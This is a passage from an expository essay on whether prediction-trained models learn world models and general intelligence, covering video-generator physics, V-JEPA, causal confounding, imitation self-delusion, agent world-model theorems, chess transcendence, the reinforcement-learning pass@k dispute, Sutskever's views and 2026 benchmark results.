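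Outside the training range, the generators imitated the most similar training example instead of applying the law. They tended to match examples by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. Colour had no effect on the motion, so a network that had learned the law would have ignored it. In the orbit experiment, a network predicted accurately without learning Newton's law, but here the predictions were wrong too.

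More recent commercial generators train on far more varied video. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity and momentum. Such clips are encouraging, but online video contains plenty of bouncing balls, so they don't show whether the model has learned a physical law or is reproducing a familiar pattern. Text prompts also make the clips harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model represents the physics of the scene or because the user wrote in the prompt that it falls.

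Researchers also score clips for visible mistakes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks five rules, including that solid objects don't pass through each other and that nothing floats without support. A clip can pass all five and still show a ball falling at the wrong rate. The survey *World Models* concluded in June 2026 that current generators capture patterns that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

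### Predicting features instead of pixels

Much of what a network must learn to reproduce every pixel of a video doesn't matter to the events. Suppose a frame has a million pixels and a ball covers 400 of them, in front of a tree whose leaves move in the wind. Because the ball is only 0.04% of the frame, the network may reduce its error more by drawing the leaves better than by keeping track of the ball. Similarly, a network trained on a long mystery novel may reduce its error more by predicting the other words better than by working out the murderer's name.

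V-JEPA, a version of LeCun's JEPA for video, hides parts of a video and uses the rest to predict the features of the missing parts, which are the numbers in the network's internal summary. The summary can leave out details such as leaves, but it could also leave out everything else. A network that gave every video the same summary would always predict it correctly and learn nothing. The training method has to prevent this, and nothing guarantees that the network keeps the features that matter for physics.

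*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used a method from infant research to test what V-JEPA had learned. Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researchers showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a video in which an object vanished while it was behind a screen. They measured surprise as the difference between the features the network predicted and those it computed from the real frames, and took the more surprising video to be the impossible one.

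V-JEPA's prediction error was significantly higher for the impossible videos on three sets of tests, although it had no built-in rules about objects. Networks that predicted pixels did much worse, scoring closer to chance. This supports LeCun's view that what a network predicts affects what it learns. It also counts against the idea that a network needs built-in knowledge of objects to predict that they will persist.

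Passing this test doesn't require learning a law of motion, however. Objects in ordinary videos rarely vanish, so a network can flag a disappearance as unusual without being able to calculate where a thrown ball will land. Kang and colleagues' generators faced a harder test because they had to get speeds and positions right outside the training range. The two results therefore don't show that predicting features would have succeeded where the generators failed.

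### From watching to acting

Learning from video answers one of Bender and Koller's objections, since the network receives images of coconuts as well as the word. Video also provides evidence about facts that people rarely write down, such as exactly how a cup tips over. But both V-JEPA and language models learn from events they did not cause.

V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) was trained first on a large amount of internet video, then on a much smaller amount of robot video that included the robot's movements. In the second stage, it learned to predict how each movement would change the features. Given a picture of a goal, a planning program could use the network to predict the results of possible movements and choose those that came closest to the goal. A robot arm used this method to pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

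This comes closer to a world model in the strong sense than the board positions found in Othello-GPT, because the network's predictions supported decisions in new settings. Most of the training was on internet video, which favours the view that watching can teach a great deal about the world. But the planning depended on the data about actions, the kind of evidence that Sutton thinks language models lack. *World Models* leaves open whether passive video alone could ever be enough.

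## Whether prediction is enough for general intelligence

A base model has learned only from what others did, even if it infers every unstated fact behind their writing. The same was true of V-JEPA 2, a video model, before its robot training. General intelligence also requires working out the effects of one's own actions and handling tasks that nobody in the training data did well.

### Observing a choice and making one

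Suppose a network trains on hospital records of an illness that is severe in half of patients. Doctors give a strong drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, but the records don't mention severity. The table shows how many patients recover.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 40% | 90% |
| Without the drug | 20% | 80% |

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones, and half of all patients have severe cases. Doctors give the drug mostly to the severe cases, which make up nine in ten treated patients but only one in ten untreated patients. Overall, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of treated patients recover, compared with 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74% of untreated patients. A network that predicts the records perfectly will give these two figures, and a hospital that relied on them would stop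 prescribing the drug, even though 65% of patients would recover if everyone received it and only 50% if nobody did.

The network's 45% correctly describes the records. It is P(recovery | drug), the recovery rate among patients whom doctors chose to treat. The 65% is P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" means giving the drug regardless of how ill the patient is. The two differ because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, so more records of the same kind would not remove the difference.

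Some kinds of text can teach a network what effect a drug has. If doctors' notes mention severity, the network can compare treated and untreated patients who are equally ill. The web also contains reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a drug, so the treated and untreated groups have about the same share of severe cases. By learning to predict these reports, a network can learn the drug's effect from experiments that other people performed. A model trained on text can therefore learn to predict the effects of actions, but it depends on what people have tried and written down.

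### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A different problem arises when a predictor starts to act on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then treats its own guess as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

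The mistake can also stop a model from learning. In a second example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability it should then assign to arm 3 being the best, and the probability it assigns if it treats its own choice as the expert's.

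| | Own choice treated as the expert's | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing arm 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After arm 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

After the failed pull, the deluded model is more confident in arm 3 than it was at the start. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three deluded runs settled mostly on a wrong arm, and one of those never tried the best arm. All three runs with the correct calculation ended up mostly choosing the best arm. So few runs can only illustrate the effect, but the table follows directly from the rules of probability.

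Language models are open to the same error because the tokens they generate are added to the input alongside the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says the menu offers cheeseburgers. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu offers tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The chatbot treats its own guess as evidence about the food because, in the training text, people who describe a menu have usually seen it.

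The paper's remedy is to let the model choose, continue from its choice, and penalise it according to what the expert would have done at that point. This teaches the model that its own earlier choices carry no information about the hidden fact. The expert must be available during training, because once the model departs from the expert's choice in a recording, the rest of the recording shows the results of a different action. Ortega and colleagues considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem.

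They expect the effect to be small when the input reveals the hidden fact, as when the customer has pasted in the menu. Reinforcement learning also partly protects a model, since it trains the model on its own outputs and scores the results. The problem therefore counts mainly against the strict version of the third claim.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind instead started with a system that acts well and proved two theorems about what it must have learned.

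Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision from partial information, such as a doctor assessing patients. The situation then changes, and the agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. For example, the doctor might move to a ward where every patient has already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If the agent still makes the best possible decisions after a large enough range of such changes, we can work out from its decisions which of the relevant variables influence which others, and how strongly. If its decisions are slightly worse, we can work out only an approximate account of these influences, which may leave out weak ones.

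The proof is based on finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose one change would make operating better than not operating by 3 units of benefit, and another would make it worse by 1. The agent learns that the first change has happened with probability q and the second otherwise. An ideal agent operates if 3q is greater than 1 − q, or equivalently if q is above 1/4. This switching point implies that one effect is three times as large as the other, and enough such comparisons reveal the whole causal structure.

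The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable. It covers only decisions that do not alter the situation, such as a diagnosis, and it holds for almost all environments, but not all.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do alter the situation, and vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action has a given result never changes. A goal is a series of up to n steps, or a choice between several such series. The agent's chance of reaching any of these goals falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate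 an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. An agent that can reach longer goals must therefore have learned more accurately how its environment works.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times and aim for either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", and its first move shows which goal it chose. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success, but when k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the agent switch goals at k = 7 can therefore estimate that the lever works about 70% of the time.

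Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random, and shows that success on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

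The exception is an agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. Even if this agent is perfect, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities in its environment. Only goals that take several steps force an agent to learn how its environment works.

### From a world model to an agent

Both theorems show that a system able to pursue many goals contains a model of its world. This does not imply that a system with such a model will pursue goals; a program that predicts storms, for example, doesn't try to avoid them.

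Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. Given an accurate causal model, one can calculate a good decision for any objective that depends on its variables. This supports the idea that a predictor could supply most of what an agent needs, but someone still has to supply an objective and a procedure for the calculation. The model also has to be causal, and a record of how two variables occur together usually doesn't show which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data cannot determine which model is right.

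A theorem about competent agents might still apply to a network that imitates them. People pursue many goals over many steps, so a network that chose as well as they do in every situation would have to contain a model of their world. However, the theorem requires success across a set of goals that includes ones people seldom pursue or write about, and low loss on ordinary text does not guarantee success on those goals.

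"Contain" here also means only that an outsider can calculate the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A system that fails may still have a good model but plan badly, so the taxi networks' failures after detours do not by themselves show that they had no map. The stronger evidence is that they treated different routes to the same intersection differently.

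### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess in *Transcendence* to test whether a network trained to imitate people can outperform them. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. They did not give the networks the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

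Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. When the networks almost always played the move they gave the highest probability, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

The improvement depends on how the network turns probabilities into moves. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six blunders, each with a 10% chance. A network that predicts these players perfectly and draws its moves at random from its predictions will also find the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most likely move, it will find the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which the players' separate mistakes cancel out. They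 prove that, in their simplified setting, a network that draws at random from its unadjusted predictions can never beat the best of the experts it learned from.

The vote fails when players make the same mistake. If the other 60% of players fall for the same trap, the network that always plays the most likely move will make that mistake every time. This may be why the third network did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the higher-rated group's moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

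The gain also came mostly from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A player can gain many rating points by avoiding a few serious blunders, without any new ideas about chess. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning, far surpassed the best earlier chess programs.

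In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging of errors from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and generated text from simulated writers who each got some facts right and others wrong. With 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, a version of GPT-2 trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly, provided it always gave its most likely answer.

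The second way is to rely on different writers for different subjects. It works even when most people share a misconception, as long as people who know the subject write about it more often than people who don't. This is probably true of much of the web, where lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. Relying on different writers also helps explain how a chatbot can cover more subjects than any one person.

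The third way is to combine facts from different writers, none of whom knows them all. If one writer knows where a woman was born and another knows who founded that town, only someone who has read both can name the founder of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will learn to combine facts if doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. This is closer to discovery than averaging is, and closer to what Sutskever had in mind when he suggested asking a network what a wiser person would do, but joining two known facts is still far from producing a new theory.

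### What reinforcement learning adds

Unlike the chess networks, which were trained only to predict, the most capable language models have also had a great deal of further training. Researchers disagree about how much of the models' ability comes from this further training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, April 2025) started a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had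 a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40.

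| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 60% |

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. When they counted only attempts that got both right, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept its lead even with many attempts.

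Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of task. After much longer reinforcement learning on more varied problems, their model solved some that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's output, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with prediction alone.

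Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A base model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would solve any problem whose answer it can write down. If training raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, that could count as either bringing out an ability or creating one. The higher success rate matters a lot in practice, because a correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only to someone who has a way to recognise it.

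Neither side shows that reinforcement learning could work without pretraining, which enables a model to produce the first successes that get rewarded. These experiments used fairly small models, and developers may since have come to rely more on reinforcement learning. In 2025, Sutskever mentioned online reports that some companies already used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The K2 Team still used most of its computing power for pretraining.

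### How much practice learning takes

Sutskever now doubts that either stage is enough. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, SSI, he gave Patel a second interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem.

He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, then fixes that one by bringing back the first. He found it hard to understand how the same models could do so well on difficult tests. One of his explanations was that developers design reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they want models to do well on.

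Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. If he is right, a high score is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

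He still credited pretraining with two strengths. Text is abundant, and developers don't have to decide in advance which skills to teach, because the text already covers much of what people think and do. He also said more pretraining had improved models at nearly everything. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

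One objection is that people learn quickly because they inherit useful abilities from evolution. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she has been recognising cars since early childhood. He thought the explanation much weaker for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to learn them. People learn those quickly too, so he inferred that they have a better general method of learning.

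Transformer reports a similar gap outside language models. Its writer logged 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida, while the system that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, she would have driven 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's real mileage. The comparison leaves out everything she had seen before she started driving, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

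Sutskever's position had changed less than the headline of the interview suggests. In 2023 he had already told Patel that this exact approach was probably "not quite going to be the AGI form factor" and that the text would run out one day. He expected the remaining work to be mostly about reliability, and compared language models to a self-driving car that seems able to do everything but still can't be trusted. He guessed that the next approach would combine existing ideas. By 2025 he thought models lacked something more basic, a principle of learning that people have. He said he had opinions about what it was but could not discuss them. SSI had raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, so he had a financial interest in the claim that the usual one falls short.

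He also questioned the goal. Humans lack most of the knowledge expected of a general AI and make up for it by learning on the job. He therefore imagined a superintelligence as rather like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession. By that standard, a model whose parameters stay fixed after release falls short, even if it passes every test when it comes out.

### Results from 2026

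Results on two benchmarks have since challenged the complaint about generalisation. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

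This is strong evidence against the idea that systems built on next-token prediction can only repeat familiar mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how efficiently they learn. Mathematics has checkable answers and is one of the areas developers train models on most heavily, so Sutskever's first student might do equally well.

ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on his complaint. Its interactive puzzles require players to discover the rules by trying things out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded a best score of 0.50% among leading models around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. The foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9%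 with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The first figure is the fair one to compare with other models, and the gap between the two shows how much the surrounding software can affect the score. In both cases, the system found out how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, which Sutton thought language models could not learn to do. The model learned the rules of each puzzle from its context, without any change to its parameters. This learning is fast, but it may not last beyond the session. Developers also had six months in which they could have trained models on similar puzzles, and the score does not measure how much practice Astra needed. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

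Astra's scores come from pretraining, post-training and software together, so they support only the looser version of the third claim. Testing the strict version would require giving Astra's base model the same problems. A network given the same post-training without first learning to predict text would almost certainly never earn a reward on Tier 4, so it would learn nothing. Pretraining is therefore necessary in practice for results like these, but this doesn't show that it is sufficient.
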